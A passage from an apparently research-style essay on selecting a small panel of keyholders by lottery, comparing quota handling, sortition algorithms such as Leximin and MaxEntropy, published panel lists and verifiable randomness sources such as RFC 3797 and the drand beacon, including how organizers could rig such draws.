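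Organizers who use census figures must still choose which characteristics to count and how to divide them into bands, and not every assembly follows the figures. The Conference on the Future of Europe gave smaller countries more seats than their share of the population. When a quota is a range, whoever runs the lottery can also steer the panel's makeup within it. Flanigan and colleagues note that a quota of 16 to 20 doesn't ensure that panels will vary over that range, since every panel in the lottery could have exactly 16 members from the group. They suggest also requiring the right average across panels, which is 18 in their example.

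### When no panel fits

Quotas can conflict with each other or with the pool, leaving no permitted panel. Gerwin and colleagues searched data from ten real assemblies for panels that matched an exact target in every band, and found none in four cases. In Kraków, which had 564 volunteers for 60 seats, the best panels still missed their targets by a total of 12 seats across all bands.

In Lausanne, 55 volunteers applied for 20 seats, and the search found only two panels that met every target. The panels shared 19 members, so those 19 people had their seats before any draw. A lottery between the two panels would only have decided which of two people got the twentieth seat.

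Looser quotas can restore the lottery, but the result depends heavily on how the organizer loosens them. Panelot, a free online tool that many organizers use, suggests looser quotas when the original ones are impossible to meet. Under its suggestion for Lausanne, the lottery chose among five panels, and 27 of the 55 volunteers had a chance of being selected. Gerwin and colleagues let their own method miss the targets by a similar total. In 10,000 draws it produced 9,986 different panels, and every volunteer appeared on at least one. An organizer that could compare such options after seeing the pool could pick the one that favored its friends.

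The organizer should therefore publish a rule for loosening quotas before it sends the invitations. Gerwin and colleagues offer a score it could use. They raise the number of seats by which each band misses its target to the power 1.6, then add up the results. Four bands each off by one seat score 4, while one band off by four scores about 9.2, so minimizing the score favors several small misses over one large one. The organizer would have to accept the lowest achievable score and draw lots among solutions that tie.

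If the quotas change whenever no possible panel can meet them, the organizer may be able to force a change by excluding volunteers. For example, disqualifying two of the four technical volunteers would leave too few to fill the three reserved seats. The organizer should have to freeze the pool and record its reason for every exclusion before anyone checks whether a panel can meet the quotas.

### Twelve seats

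A panel of twelve is small for this kind of balancing. FIDE considers about 25 people the minimum for representing even a small community and 35 to 50 the best size for matching a population. Half of the panels in an OECD database have 40 members or fewer. Spada and Peixoto calculate that if 60% of the public favors a policy, support on a random panel of 40 will usually fall between 45% and 75%. For a panel of 12, the same calculation gives a range from about 32% to 88%.

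Organizers have nevertheless applied long lists of quotas to panels of nearly this size. De Azevedo and Gölz's data include two panels of 13, each with 30 quotas, and permitted panels existed in both cases even though one of the pools had only 37 people. But each seat is a large share of such a small panel. For a group that makes up a quarter of the population, a margin of one seat either way allows 24% to 26% of a panel of 100, but 17% to 33% of a panel of 12. A group with less than 4% of the population is due less than half a seat on a panel of 12.

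Combinations of traits are even harder to represent. A panel of 12 can include one person from every combination of two sexes, two education levels and three age bands, but that uses all its seats. Spada and Peixoto calculate that a panel would need 1,250 people to cover every combination of sex with five categories each of age, income, education and location.

But a small panel also needs quotas more than a large one does. If half the pool are women, a plain draw of 12 will produce nine or more people of the same sex about 15% of the time. A group that makes up a tenth of the pool will get no seat about 28% of the time. The sensible compromise is probably to set loose quotas for two or three characteristics, which is close to the two or three strict targets that sampling organizations often recommend for small panels.

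Another option is to draw a panel of 100 with the usual quotas and then choose 12 of its members with equal chances. Nobody could then have more than a 12% chance of a key, however rare their traits. But the final 12 would be lopsided fairly often. If 50 of the 100 were women, nine or more keyholders would be of the same sex about 12% of the time. The organizer would also lose its guaranteed technical seats and would have to rely on expert advisers without keys.

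## The selection algorithm and the published list of panels

A pool of 200 volunteers contains about 6 × 10^18 different groups of twelve, and an organizer who sets quotas has to find one that meets them all. Each group is quick to check, but checking every group would take far too long. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, showed that finding a permitted panel is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every possible pool would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Nobody has found such a method. The problem is NP-hard even when the quotas cover only three characteristics.

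Real pools are small enough for good software to handle, but outsiders can't easily see what the software does. They can check whether the final panel meets the quotas, but they can't tell from one panel who else could have been on it, or how likely that was. Choosing the algorithm therefore gives the organizer influence that is hard to notice.

### From greedy draws to Leximin

The older algorithms fill the seats one at a time. At each step, the software uses a rule of thumb to find volunteers who seem unlikely to make a quota impossible to meet later, then picks one of them at random. The Sortition Foundation, a British organization that recruits citizens' assemblies, used one such greedy method, now known as Legacy.

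Nobody sets the selection probabilities in a greedy draw, and they can be very unequal. Flanigan and colleagues ran Legacy many times on data from ten real assemblies, and in nine of them some volunteers had almost no chance of selection. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. With equal probabilities, each volunteer would have had a 6.4% chance, but the least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.03% chance. Volunteers with certain combinations of traits had low chances, so a greedy draw can keep some kinds of people off the panel without anyone deleting their names. An organizer could find out which kinds by running the software a few thousand times before the real draw.

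Leximin, the algorithm that replaced Legacy at the Sortition Foundation, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow. It then does the same for the second-lowest, and so on. In the largest pool, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%. In the typical assembly, nearly half the volunteers had a chance under Legacy that was below the lowest chance under Leximin. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used Leximin for more than 40 panels.

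### How column generation builds a lottery

Leximin relies on a technique called column generation, which builds up a short list of panels:

1. The software starts with a few permitted panels.
2. It gives each panel on the list a chance of being drawn, and adjusts these chances until the volunteers' selection probabilities are as fair as this list allows.
3. It searches for another permitted panel that would improve fairness the most.
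4. It adds that panel and returns to step 2. When no further panel would help, it draws one panel from the list according to the chances it has found.

The list can be short because of a theorem by the mathematician Carathéodory. For a pool of 200 people, it implies that a lottery over at most 200 panels can match each person's selection probability in any larger lottery. So the software may produce a couple of hundred panels and give every other permitted panel no chance of being chosen.

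Many lotteries can produce the same selection probabilities, though. Suppose Ann, Bob, Cem and Dee compete for two seats. One lottery uses a coin toss to seat either Ann and Bob or Cem and Dee. Another picks one of the six possible pairs with equal probability. Each person has a 50% chance of a seat in both lotteries, but Ann and Bob serve together half the time in the first and only a sixth of the time in the second.

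This difference matters a great deal for keyholders because an organizer needs several supporters on the same panel. De Azevedo and Gölz point out that with column generation, details of the software determine which of these lotteries is used. An organizer could probably try different settings or starting panels and keep the version in which its supporters tend to appear together, while everyone's selection probability remained as fair as promised.

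### MaxEntropy: an equal chance for every permitted panel

MaxEntropy, which de Azevedo and Gölz published in April 2026, removes this choice by giving every permitted panel the same chance. The rule is to draw twelve volunteers at random, and to redraw all twelve until the group meets the quotas. That group becomes the panel. Once the organizer has fixed the pool, the quotas and the panel size, only one lottery fits this description.

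Literally repeating the draw could take practically forever when the quotas are strict, so the software counts panels instead. It goes through the pool one person at a time and keeps a tally, z, of the seats filled so far in each band. Let φ(i, z) be the number of ways to complete a permitted panel using only person i and those after them. Since person i either gets a seat or doesn't,

φ(i, z) = φ(i + 1, z + w(i)) + φ(i + 1, z),

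where w(i) adds one to the tally for each of person i's traits. The software then gives person i a seat with probability φ(i + 1, z + w(i)) / φ(i, z), the share of the possible completions that include them. With no quotas, 200 volunteers and 12 seats, this formula gives the first person a 6% chance, as it should.

A complete count would still need about 3 × 10^29 steps for many real assemblies. De Azevedo and Gölz shorten it by grouping volunteers with identical traits and dropping tallies that can't lead to a permitted panel. If including some quotas would still take too much computation, the software leaves them out of the count and redraws until a panel meets them too. The result is still a uniform draw from the permitted panels.

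This worked for 78 of their 86 real lotteries. The eight failures all had at least eight characteristics, and most had large panels. It worked for both lotteries with 13 seats, so it should work easily for a panel of twelve keyholders with a few loose quotas.

MaxEntropy also treats similar people more equally than Leximin does. Under MaxEntropy, two volunteers with identical traits have the same chance of being selected and the same chance of serving alongside any third person. Column generation doesn't guarantee equal chances of serving together, so it can pair one of them with the organizer's friends much more often than the other.

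### Volunteers who misreport their traits

Volunteers usually report their own traits, and some could improve their chances of selection by lying. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) includes accounts from people who run these lotteries. According to them, volunteers who lie mostly seem to act alone and tend to claim membership of groups that few volunteers belong to, especially when the claim is hard to check.

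Leximin is particularly vulnerable to this because it raises low probabilities without regard to how high others become. Suppose 200 people volunteer for 12 seats, and the quotas require exactly six people from rural areas and exactly six who are worried about AI. The pool contains

- 51 urban people who are not worried,
- 50 rural people who are worried,
- 98 rural people who are not worried,
- 1 urban person who is worried.

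To meet both quotas, a panel must include as many unworried rural people as worried urban people. Each panel can therefore include at most one of the 98 unworried rural volunteers, and only if it also includes the one worried urban volunteer. Leximin selects her for every panel to make their chances as high as possible.

If one of the 51 unworried urban volunteers claims to be worried, the pool appears to contain two worried urban volunteers, and Leximin seats both every time. The lie raises that volunteer's chance of a seat from about 10% to 100%.

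Baharav and Flanigan designed an algorithm called Goldilocks to keep selection probabilities from being either too low or too high. It minimizes

max(π) / (k/n) + γ × (k/n) / min(π).

Here max(π) and min(π) are the highest and lowest selection probabilities, n is the size of the pool, and k is the number of seats, so k/n is an equal share. The number γ sets how much weight low probabilities get compared with high ones, and Baharav and Flanigan mostly use 1. In the example, an equal share is 6%. After the lie, Goldilocks gives the two supposedly worried urban volunteers 42% each, which is seven times an equal share, and the unworried rural volunteers about 0.9% each, which is about a seventh of an equal share. The score is 7 + 7 = 14. Leximin's probabilities would score about 19.6.

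| Algorithm | Liar's chance when honest | Liar's chance after lying |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 9.8% | 100% |
| Goldilocks | 10.6% | 42% |
| MaxEntropy | 10.5% | 50% |

The lie still pays well under all three, because the quotas make worried urban people valuable on any panel that includes unworried rural ones.

Larger pools can reduce the gain from lying. Baharav and Flanigan proved that if c people in a pool of n lie, and every combination of traits in the pool has many members, Goldilocks limits the rise in any liar's chance to a constant times √c/n. Under Leximin, the rise in the worst case is at least a constant times c/n. If a tenth of the pool lies, enlarging the pool therefore shrinks the possible gain under Goldilocks but leaves it about the same under Leximin.

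They also tested the algorithms on nine real pools. In seven, Goldilocks's lowest and highest selection probabilities were both within 10% of the best possible. In one pool, Leximin's highest probability was 3.5 times what it needed to be. In four pools, however, the quotas guaranteed at least one volunteer a seat under every algorithm.

De Azevedo and Gölz proved a similar guarantee for MaxEntropy, but it means little for a small panel. It assumes that some permitted panel uses only common combinations of traits, each with at least κn + k members in the pool. In that case, nobody's selection probability can exceed k / (κ^k × n). If a panel needs at least two such combinations, κ must be below 1/2, so for 12 seats the limit is higher than 12 × 2^12 / n, or 49,152 / n. For pools of up to about 49,000 people, that limit is above 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The theorem doesn't show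 that MaxEntropy does better than this, though it may well do much better in practice, as it did in the example.

The organizer sees the replies as they come in and could tell its friends which scarce traits to claim, while an ordinary volunteer has to guess. Age and address are easy to check against documents, but opinions and diets aren't. A keyholder lottery with a quota on attitudes to AI would be vulnerable to this kind of coaching whichever algorithm it used.

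### What the tests on real lotteries found

De Azevedo and Gölz compared the four algorithms on the lotteries that all four could handle, using 47 for the fairness measures and 39 for the diversity measures.

| Measure | Legacy | Leximin | Goldilocks | MaxEntropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest selection probability (median lottery) | 0.1% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Lowest selection probability (average) | 2.1% | 8.0% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
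| Highest selection probability (average) | 87.6% | 97.5% | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| Inequality of probabilities (Gini coefficient, 0 means equal) | 0.505 | 0.441 | 0.443 | 0.478 |
| Variety of trait combinations on a panel (higher is more varied) | 0.908 | 0.823 | 0.830 | 0.914 |
| Correlation between traits on a panel (lower is better) | 0.602 | 0.655 | 0.651 | 0.599 |

MaxEntropy produced the most varied panels but left some volunteers with very little chance of being selected. Leximin and Goldilocks were fairer to individuals.

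The lower variety seems to come from column generation rather than from the aim of fairness. De Azevedo and Gölz also built a version called FairMaxEntropy, which takes its target selection probabilities from Leximin or Goldilocks and looks for the most random lottery that produces them. It gives each volunteer a weight, makes a panel's chance proportional to the product of its members' weights, and adjusts the weights until the selection probabilities come close to the targets. With Leximin's targets, the variety score rose from 0.823 to 0.910. But FairMaxEntropy takes much more computing and finished only 48 of the 86 lotteries with those targets.

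The researchers also tested traits without quotas. For each lottery, they removed the quotas on one characteristic, such as age, ran the algorithms with the rest, and measured how often the panels met the removed quotas by chance. For column generation, the probability was exactly zero in many cases, because none of the few panels on its list met them. MaxEntropy gives every permitted panel a chance, though sometimes a tiny one, so its probability is above zero whenever at least one permitted panel meets the removed quotas.

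A keyholder lottery can't have a quota for every trait, and the one it leaves out might matter most, such as willingness to refuse a powerful company. Column generation could produce a few hundred panels that all have too few such people, even if nobody intended it. That seems a good reason to prefer MaxEntropy for keyholders. Its main drawback is that it gives some volunteers a low chance of being selected, which should be less of a problem with two or three loose quotas than with the long lists in these tests. If the lowest chances were still too small, FairMaxEntropy would be worth the extra computing.

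### A list that anyone can count

A good selection algorithm is little use if the organizer can claim to have run it and then announce a panel it chose itself. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia study a published-list lottery that lets the public see the final selection. The organizer uses software to prepare 1,000 permitted panels, some of which may be identical, and numbers them from 000 to 999. It publishes the list, with code numbers in place of names. Then it draws three digits in public with lottery machines, and the panel with that number gets the seats.

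Anyone can work out a volunteer's chance of selection by counting the panels that include them. A volunteer who appears on 60 of the 1,000 panels has a 6% chance. Observers can also check that every panel meets the quotas and watch the balls being drawn. The organization Of By For tried this in Michigan in 2020, with a list that was nearly as fair as the best lottery Leximin could find.

An organizer can make such a list in two ways. The first is for an organizer that has used column generation and so already has a short list of panels, each with an exact probability. It can round each probability to a whole number of thousandths. Flanigan and colleagues proved that a suitable rounding method changes nobody's selection probability by more than k/m, where k is the number of seats and m is the length of the list. With 12 seats and 1,000 panels, the limit is 1.2 percentage points. In tests on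 11 real pools, the changes were close to zero.

MaxEntropy has far too many panels to list with their chances, so the organizer has to draw m of them independently and publish those. De Azevedo and Gölz show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every volunteer's share of the list is then within

√( (ln(2n) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

of the correct selection probability. For a pool of 200, a list of 1,000 and δ = 1%, this gives 7.3 percentage points, which is more than the 6% that an equal share would be. A list of 10,000 reduces it to 2.3 points and needs only one more digit in the public draw.

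The bound is conservative. A volunteer with a 6% chance should appear on about 60 of 1,000 sampled panels, and the typical error is only about 7 or 8 panels. In a pool of 200, a few people would probably be on about 40 panels and a few others on about 80. If the sampling was honest, none of them has been treated unfairly, since drawing 1,000 panels at random and then picking one of them at random is the same as drawing one panel at random. But someone on 40 panels might find that hard to believe, which is another reason to use a longer list.

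### The Bundestag's public draw

The German parliament, the Bundestag, used a published-list lottery in 2023 to choose the 160 members of its citizens' assembly on nutrition. The Bundestag's plan, *So funktioniert die Auslosung* (2023), set targets for six characteristics: federal state, size of town, age, sex, education, and whether a person was vegetarian or vegan. The organizers would generate many possible assemblies using the procedure of Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, then number each one. A few days before the draw, every volunteer would receive the numbers of all the assemblies they were on, so they could follow the result live.

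The draw largely went as planned. Mehr Demokratie, a German association that promotes citizen participation, reports in *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* that 19,327 people in 82 municipalities received invitations. Of these, 2,220 had volunteered by the July 17 deadline, and an algorithm then produced 1,000 possible assemblies. Bärbel Bas, the president of the Bundestag, drew one of them in public on July 21.

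With 160 seats for 2,220 volunteers, the average volunteer was on about 72 of the 1,000 assemblies. Anyone who received far fewer numbers could have asked why. But the organizers had only four days to generate the assemblies and send out the numbers, which left little time for complaints.

The plan promised volunteers their own numbers but did not provide for publishing the whole list. With only their own numbers, volunteers can't check whether the other assemblies meet the targets or whether certain people always appear together. A keyholder lottery should publish the whole list with code numbers.

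The plan also relied on volunteers to describe their own diets. Vegetarians and vegans make up about 12% of the population, so their target was 19 of the 160 seats, but the organizers expected them to make up a much larger share of the volunteers. If 30% of the volunteers had been vegetarian or vegan, their average chance of selection would have been about 3%, compared with 9% for everyone else. A vegetarian could then have tripled her chance by claiming to eat meat.

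### Choosing among possible lists

A public draw protects only the choice among the panels on the list. A dishonest organizer could still secretly generate many lists and publish the one it likes best.

How much would that help? In the example of the twelve keys, 40% of the pool favors the organizer's plan, and a randomly drawn panel has a 5.7% chance of containing the eight supporters needed to approve it. On an honest list of 1,000 panels, about 57 will be favorable. The number varies from list to list, and the share of favorable panels has a standard deviation of

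√(0.057 × 0.943 / 1,000) ≈ 0.73 percentage points.

If the organizer generates 1,000 such lists, the best one will on average be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Its share of favorable panels will therefore be about 5.7% + 3.24 × 0.73%, or 8.1%, up from 5.7% for an average list. The organizer will still fail more than nine times out of ten because the final draw remains random. Even with a million lists, its chance of success would stay below 10%.

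This calculation assumes that the software samples the panels independently, that no quotas apply, and that the share of favorable panels roughly follows a normal distribution. It also assumes that the organizer knows how every volunteer would vote. An organizer that had to guess would gain less. Finally, it assumes that the organizer does not know which number will be drawn. If it did, it would need only one favorable panel, in the right place on the list.

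The organizer also gains more from a shorter list. Choosing the best of 1,000 lists would give the organizer a chance of about 14% if each list had 100 panels, but only about 6.5% if each had 10,000. A long list can still contain few different panels if it is made by column generation. If a list of 1,000 panels consisted of 100 panels repeated ten times each, the organizer would gain as much as from a list of 100.

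An organizer could do far better by building the list by hand. With a pool of 200 people that includes 80 supporters, the organizer could prepare 600 panels with 8 supporters each and 400 panels with none, and spread the places evenly. Every volunteer, supporter or not, would appear on exactly 60 panels and have a 6% chance of selection. But the organizer would have a 60% chance of a panel that approves its plan.

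No list that gives everyone an equal chance can do better than that, because supporters hold an average of 4.8 seats per panel. A successful panel needs 8, so at most 4.8/8, or 60%, of the panels can succeed. The same reasoning gives the limit for other levels of support.

| Share of the pool that favors the plan | Chance of approval with an honest list | With the best of 1,000 sampled lists | With a hand-built list |
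|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06% | about 0.4% | 30% |
| 40% | 5.7% | 8.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 19.4% | 23.4% | 75% |

At 20% support, favorable panels are too rare for the normal approximation, so that row uses the binomial distribution. At 40% support, a hand-built list would also raise the chance of a blocking group of five from 56% to 96%.

Demographic quotas would make such a list harder to build, but probably not by much, since demographics only weakly predict people's opinions. Counting how often each volunteer appears wouldn't reveal the trick, even though allowing that count is the main attraction of a published list.

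Counting how often each pair of people appears on the same panel might expose the hand-built list. On a properly generated list without quotas, any two people in the pool of 200 should share about 3.3 of the 1,000 panels. On the hand-built list, two supporters would share 5.3 on average, while a supporter and an opponent would share 2. With 19,900 pairs to compare, a statistician could find the two camps without knowing anybody's opinion. Quotas and column generation also put some people together more often without any manipulation, so the statistician would need a properly generated list for comparison.

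Leaving the organizer no choice of list is safer. With MaxEntropy, the pool, the quotas and the panel size determine the lottery, so the organizer could publish its software in advance and take the random number that generates the list from a source it doesn't control. Anyone with the pool data could then run the same software and get the same 1,000 panels. With column generation, the organizer would also have to specify the optimization software, its version and its settings in advance, because each might change which panels are on the list.

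## Where the random number comes from

In every verifiable draw, the organizer publicly fixes the list, the algorithm and the source of the random number before the number appears. The source must be one the organizer can't influence. Once the number appears, the organizer has nothing left to decide, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

The order matters because an organizer that knows the seed before it fixes the list can keep making harmless-looking changes, such as sorting the names differently, until the draw produces a panel that would approve its plan. In the example of the twelve keys, when 40% of the pool favors the plan, 5.7% of random panels would approve it. The organizer would therefore need about 17 attempts on average, which software can run with little effort.

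*A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives a longer list of things to settle beforehand. For a keyholder lottery, these would be the exact source and time of the random number, the pool, the number of seats, the selection program, and what happens if the source fails. The organizer writes all this down and publishes a hash of it. A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same code. The published hash is therefore a commitment that binds the organizer to the text before revealing it. Kelsey and colleagues make the seed by hashing this commitment together with the random number, so an altered list would give a different seed.

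A seed of unknown origin can cause trouble for decades, even if nobody cheated. In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves that much of the internet's cryptography depends on. Their parameters came from seeds that nobody could explain. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) reports the usual story, that a mathematician had hashed some English sentences and later forgotten them. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from a computer's clock. The method yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows yet why the others are missing.

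The clock would be a bad source of randomness for a keyholder lottery. If the software took its seed from the time in seconds, the organizer could get a favorable panel by waiting, on average, only about 17 seconds before running the draw.

### Balls, dice and the draft lottery of 1969

Physical draws let people watch the random number appear. In ancient Athens, officials chose jurors with a kleroterion, a stone slab with rows of slots. Each candidate handed in a ticket with his name on it, and an official put the tickets in the slots. A tube beside the rows held black and white balls in random order, and the official released one ball for each row. Everyone in the row served if the ball was white and was dismissed if it was black.

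The man who inserted the tickets couldn't change anyone's individual chances, but he could put friends in the same row so that they served together or not at all, much as someone building a list of panels by hand can. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a text attributed to Aristotle, explains that the Athenians chose this man by lot too, so that the same person couldn't cheat every time.

Poor mixing can bias a draw even when it is held in public. On December 1, 1969, the United States held a televised lottery to decide the order in which it would draft young men during the Vietnam War. Officials put each of the 366 possible birthdays into a plastic capsule. They added the capsules to a box one month at a time, starting with January, and mixed in each new month, so the January capsules got mixed many times and the December ones very little. When the officials poured the capsules into a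 deep jar, many of the later dates seem to have ended up near the top, where people reached first.

A low number meant an early call-up. The average number was 201 for January birthdays and 122 for December birthdays, while a fair draw should give about 184 for each month. The government eventually called men with numbers up to 195, which covered 26 of the 31 December birthdays but only 14 of the 31 January ones. The correlation between the day of the year and the draft number was −0.23, and a fair draw would produce a correlation that strong less than once in 10,000 times. For the next lottery, in 1970, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) put the dates and the numbers in random order before officials drew them from two separate drums.

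If a keyholder lottery loaded its capsules in order of registration and mixed them this badly, an organizer could help its friends just by telling them to register last.

Modern lottery machines mix much better, but a fair draw still depends on the people who handle the balls. In 1980, a television presenter and his accomplices rigged Pennsylvania's three-digit game by injecting paint to weigh down every ball except the 4s and 6s. That left only eight likely results, and 666 came up. Heavy betting on those eight numbers helped expose the fraud. A rigged keyholder lottery would leave no betting pattern to investigate.

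Dice are easier to protect because everyone can bring their own. Colorado officials roll ten-sided dice in public to produce a 20-digit seed, which they use to choose ballots for election audits. In a keyholder lottery, several rival groups could each roll a ten-sided die at the same moment and keep the last digit of the total. That digit is fair if at least one die is fair, even if the others are loaded. Three rounds would pick one panel from a published list of 1,000.

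### A lottery that anyone can check from home

The Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, sets technical standards for the internet, and its members live all over the world. Each year it draws ten volunteers to vote on a committee that nominates its leaders. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, a document better known as RFC 3797, describes a draw that none of them has to attend:

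1. The administrator publishes a numbered list of volunteers, allows time for disputes, and closes the list.
2. The administrator announces the exact algorithm and the future public events that will supply the randomness, such as particular runs of government lotteries.
3. After those events, anyone can write the results as a single string of characters in a standard form. Each number ends with a period, the numbers from each source go from smallest to largest, and a slash follows each source.
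4. A computer adds a counter to both ends of the string and hashes it. The counter is 0 for the first pick, 1 for the second, and so on. The computer treats each hash as a very large whole number.
5. It divides that number by the number of people still on the list. The remainder plus one gives the position of the next person selected, whose name then comes off the list.

Eastlake's worked example has 25 volunteers and three invented sources. A four-digit lottery gives 9319, the winning horses at a racetrack are 2, 5, 12, 8 and 10, and a six-number lottery gives 9, 18, 26, 34, 41 and 45. The resulting string is

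`9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./`

The first four picks go as follows.

| Pick | People left on the list | Remainder | Position | Person selected (original number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 16 | 17 | Lee (17) |
| 2 | 24 | 6 | 7 | Doc (7) |
| 3 | 23 | 1 | 2 | Mary (2) |
| 4 | 22 | 13 | 14 | Charity (16) |

Charity is number 16 on the original list but number 14 by the fourth pick, because Mary and Doc, who were ahead of her, have been removed.

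This method doesn't account for quotas, but a keyholder lottery could use the same string with a published list of panels. Dividing the first hash by 1,000 leaves a remainder of 241, so the 242nd panel on the list would get the seats.

The strict format rules remove choices the administrator could otherwise make after seeing the lottery results. Newspapers may report the numbers in the order drawn or in numerical order. Six numbers can be arranged in 720 orders, each giving a different hash, so an administrator free to choose the order could get almost any kind of panel.

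Changing the list afterwards would be just as powerful. If the administrator in the example added one name at the end, the first division would be by 26 instead of 25, and the first pick would be number 22, Sloth, instead of Lee. Eastlake therefore insists that the numbering never change after publication. Anyone whose eligibility is still disputed stays on the list, and the administrator skips them if they are drawn and prove ineligible. Without this rule, an administrator with four disputed names could keep or delete each one after seeing the random numbers, and so choose from 16 different draws.

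Eastlake also warns against stock prices and trading volumes, which the IETF found to be ambiguous. Companies merge, exchanges suspend trading, and a newspaper may switch from reporting volumes in thousands to hundreds. By then it is usually too late to name a new source without arousing suspicion, so the administrator has to pick a reasonable reading of the data and hope people trust the choice. Government lotteries cause fewer problems, and anyone who rigged one would almost certainly be after the prize money.

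IANA, which manages the internet's root key, also used an earlier version of the method in February 2003 to choose the prefix that marks domain names in non-Latin scripts. Choosing at random kept people from guessing the prefix and claiming valuable names early.

Eastlake (2024) proposed an update with a newer hash function and a way to draw replacements, but the draft expired in December 2024 without replacing the original.

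### How much randomness a draw needs

A bit is the amount of randomness in one fair coin toss, so n bits can produce 2^n different results. For every possible panel to have a chance, the seed needs at least as many results as there are panels. The number of ways to choose 12 people from 1,000 is

1,000! / (12! × 988!) ≈ 2 × 10^27,

and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 90.7. A seed therefore needs about 91 bits.

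| Draw | Possible results | Bits needed | Ten-sided dice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 listed panels | 1,000 | 10.0 | 3 |
| 10 people from 100 | 2 × 10^13 | 44.0 | 14 |
| 12 people from 200 | 6 × 10^18 | 62.4 | 19 |
| 12 people from 1,000 | 2 × 10^27 | 90.7 | 28 |

Eastlake estimates that the five main numbers in one drawing of Powerball or Mega Millions, the big American lotteries, contain about 24 bits. A four-digit daily game has a little over 13. So 91 bits would take four of the big drawings.

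In practice, fewer bits can be enough. Eastlake calculates that 40 bits would make everyone's chances almost exactly equal in a draw like the IETF's, even though some groups of ten could never be chosen.

A much smaller seed is risky because the organizer can work through every possible result in advance. A four-digit lottery has only 10,000 results. Before announcing how it will sort the names, an organizer could test 1,000 orders against all 10,000 results and keep the order with the most favorable results. This would raise its chance of getting an approving panel from 5.7% to about 6.5%. With a 40-bit seed, the share of favorable results would vary so little between orders that this search would gain almost nothing.

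Choosing one panel from a published list of 1,000 takes only ten random bits, and this small number is an advantage because the public can also inspect every possible result. But the software that generates the list needs its own, much larger seed, and the organizer has to freeze the pool before that seed appears.

When a seed combines several sources, the last one needs to carry much of the randomness. Suppose a seed combines a big lottery drawn on Monday with a trading figure due on Tuesday that has 16 plausible values. On Monday night, anyone can calculate the 16 panels that are still possible. A trader with some influence over Tuesday's figure could then push it toward the value that produces the panel they want. If the big lottery comes last, millions of results remain possible until the draw, and a cheat would have to control exactly which balls are drawn.

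Each additional source of randomness adds a chance of a delay or cancellation that forces the administrator to improvise, so more sources don't always make a draw safer. Eastlake recommends three or four and considers ten too many.

### Beacons with a single operator

An organizer who uses a randomness beacon doesn't have to depend on lottery schedules. NIST launched a prototype beacon in 2013, and its current design publishes a pulse of 512 random bits every minute. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, each pulse combines the output of at least two separate generators and carries a time stamp and a digital signature. Each pulse also includes a hash of the previous one, so if someone altered an old pulse, the later ones would no longer match.

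These features protect the record of past pulses better than the next pulse. Kelsey and colleagues describe how an attacker who controlled the beacon's main software could prepare pulses in advance and leak them to an accomplice, or try many values and publish the most favorable one. If the signing device can produce about a million signatures a minute, the attacker can get a result that would normally come up about one time in a million.

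One corrupt insider working with the organizer could therefore decide the draw. Even if only 20% of the pool supported the plan, about one panel in 1,700 would contain the eight supporters needed to approve it, so a million tries would be far more than they needed. Limiting the signing device's speed would reduce the number of tries, and adding outside data to the pulses at set times would keep anyone from preparing them too far ahead.

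A safer approach is to combine beacons run by different organizations. In the scheme of Kelsey and colleagues, every pulse contains a commitment to a secret random value that the beacon reveals in its next pulse. The user collects the commitments from two beacons, waits a minute, checks that each revealed value matches its commitment, and hashes everything together. Neither beacon can choose its value after seeing the other's, so the seed is fair if at least one beacon is honest.

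However, a dishonest beacon operator could wait a few seconds to see the other beacon's value, calculate the result, and fake a power failure if they dislike it. Under the instructions, the user must abandon the attempt if a pulse is missing or invalid. If the organizer tries again with later pulses, the dishonest operator gets a second draw. Kelsey and colleagues' guide was still a draft in January 2025, when NIST said it was continuing to develop the guide.

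### drand: a beacon with its own keyholders

The randomness beacon drand divides control among many operators, much as multiparty control would for an AI cluster. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, helped launch the League of Entropy, the network that runs drand, and introduces it in *Inside the Entropy*.

drand's *Cryptography* explains the method. During setup, the operators jointly create a public key and a matching private key, but each receives only a share of the private key and nobody ever sees the whole. In every round, each operator uses its share to sign the round number. Once enough of these partial signatures are available, anyone can combine them into one full signature and check it against the public key. The hash of that signature is the random number.

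Any sufficiently large group of operators produces the same signature, so each round has only one valid result. An operator can't try different values or influence the outcome by staying silent.

The threshold must be more than half of the operators. According to drand's *Security Model*, attackers who control fewer operators than the threshold can't predict the numbers. If they reach the threshold, they can calculate every future number but can't change them.

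If the organizer were part of the conspiracy, predicting the seed would be enough to rig a keyholder lottery. The organizer could adjust the list while preparing it until the seed would select the panel it wanted. Freezing the list early wouldn't prevent this, because the organizer would already know the seed.

An attacker that controlled fewer operators than the threshold could still delay a round. If it knocked enough honest operators offline, the others would need its signature to finish the round, so it could see the number first and delay its release to everyone else. The organizer's rules should therefore name a particular round and require everyone to wait for it, however late it is. In the version of drand that signs only the round number, a delay doesn't change the result. If the rules switched to another round after an hour, an attacker that disliked the first number could get a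 second draw by delaying it.

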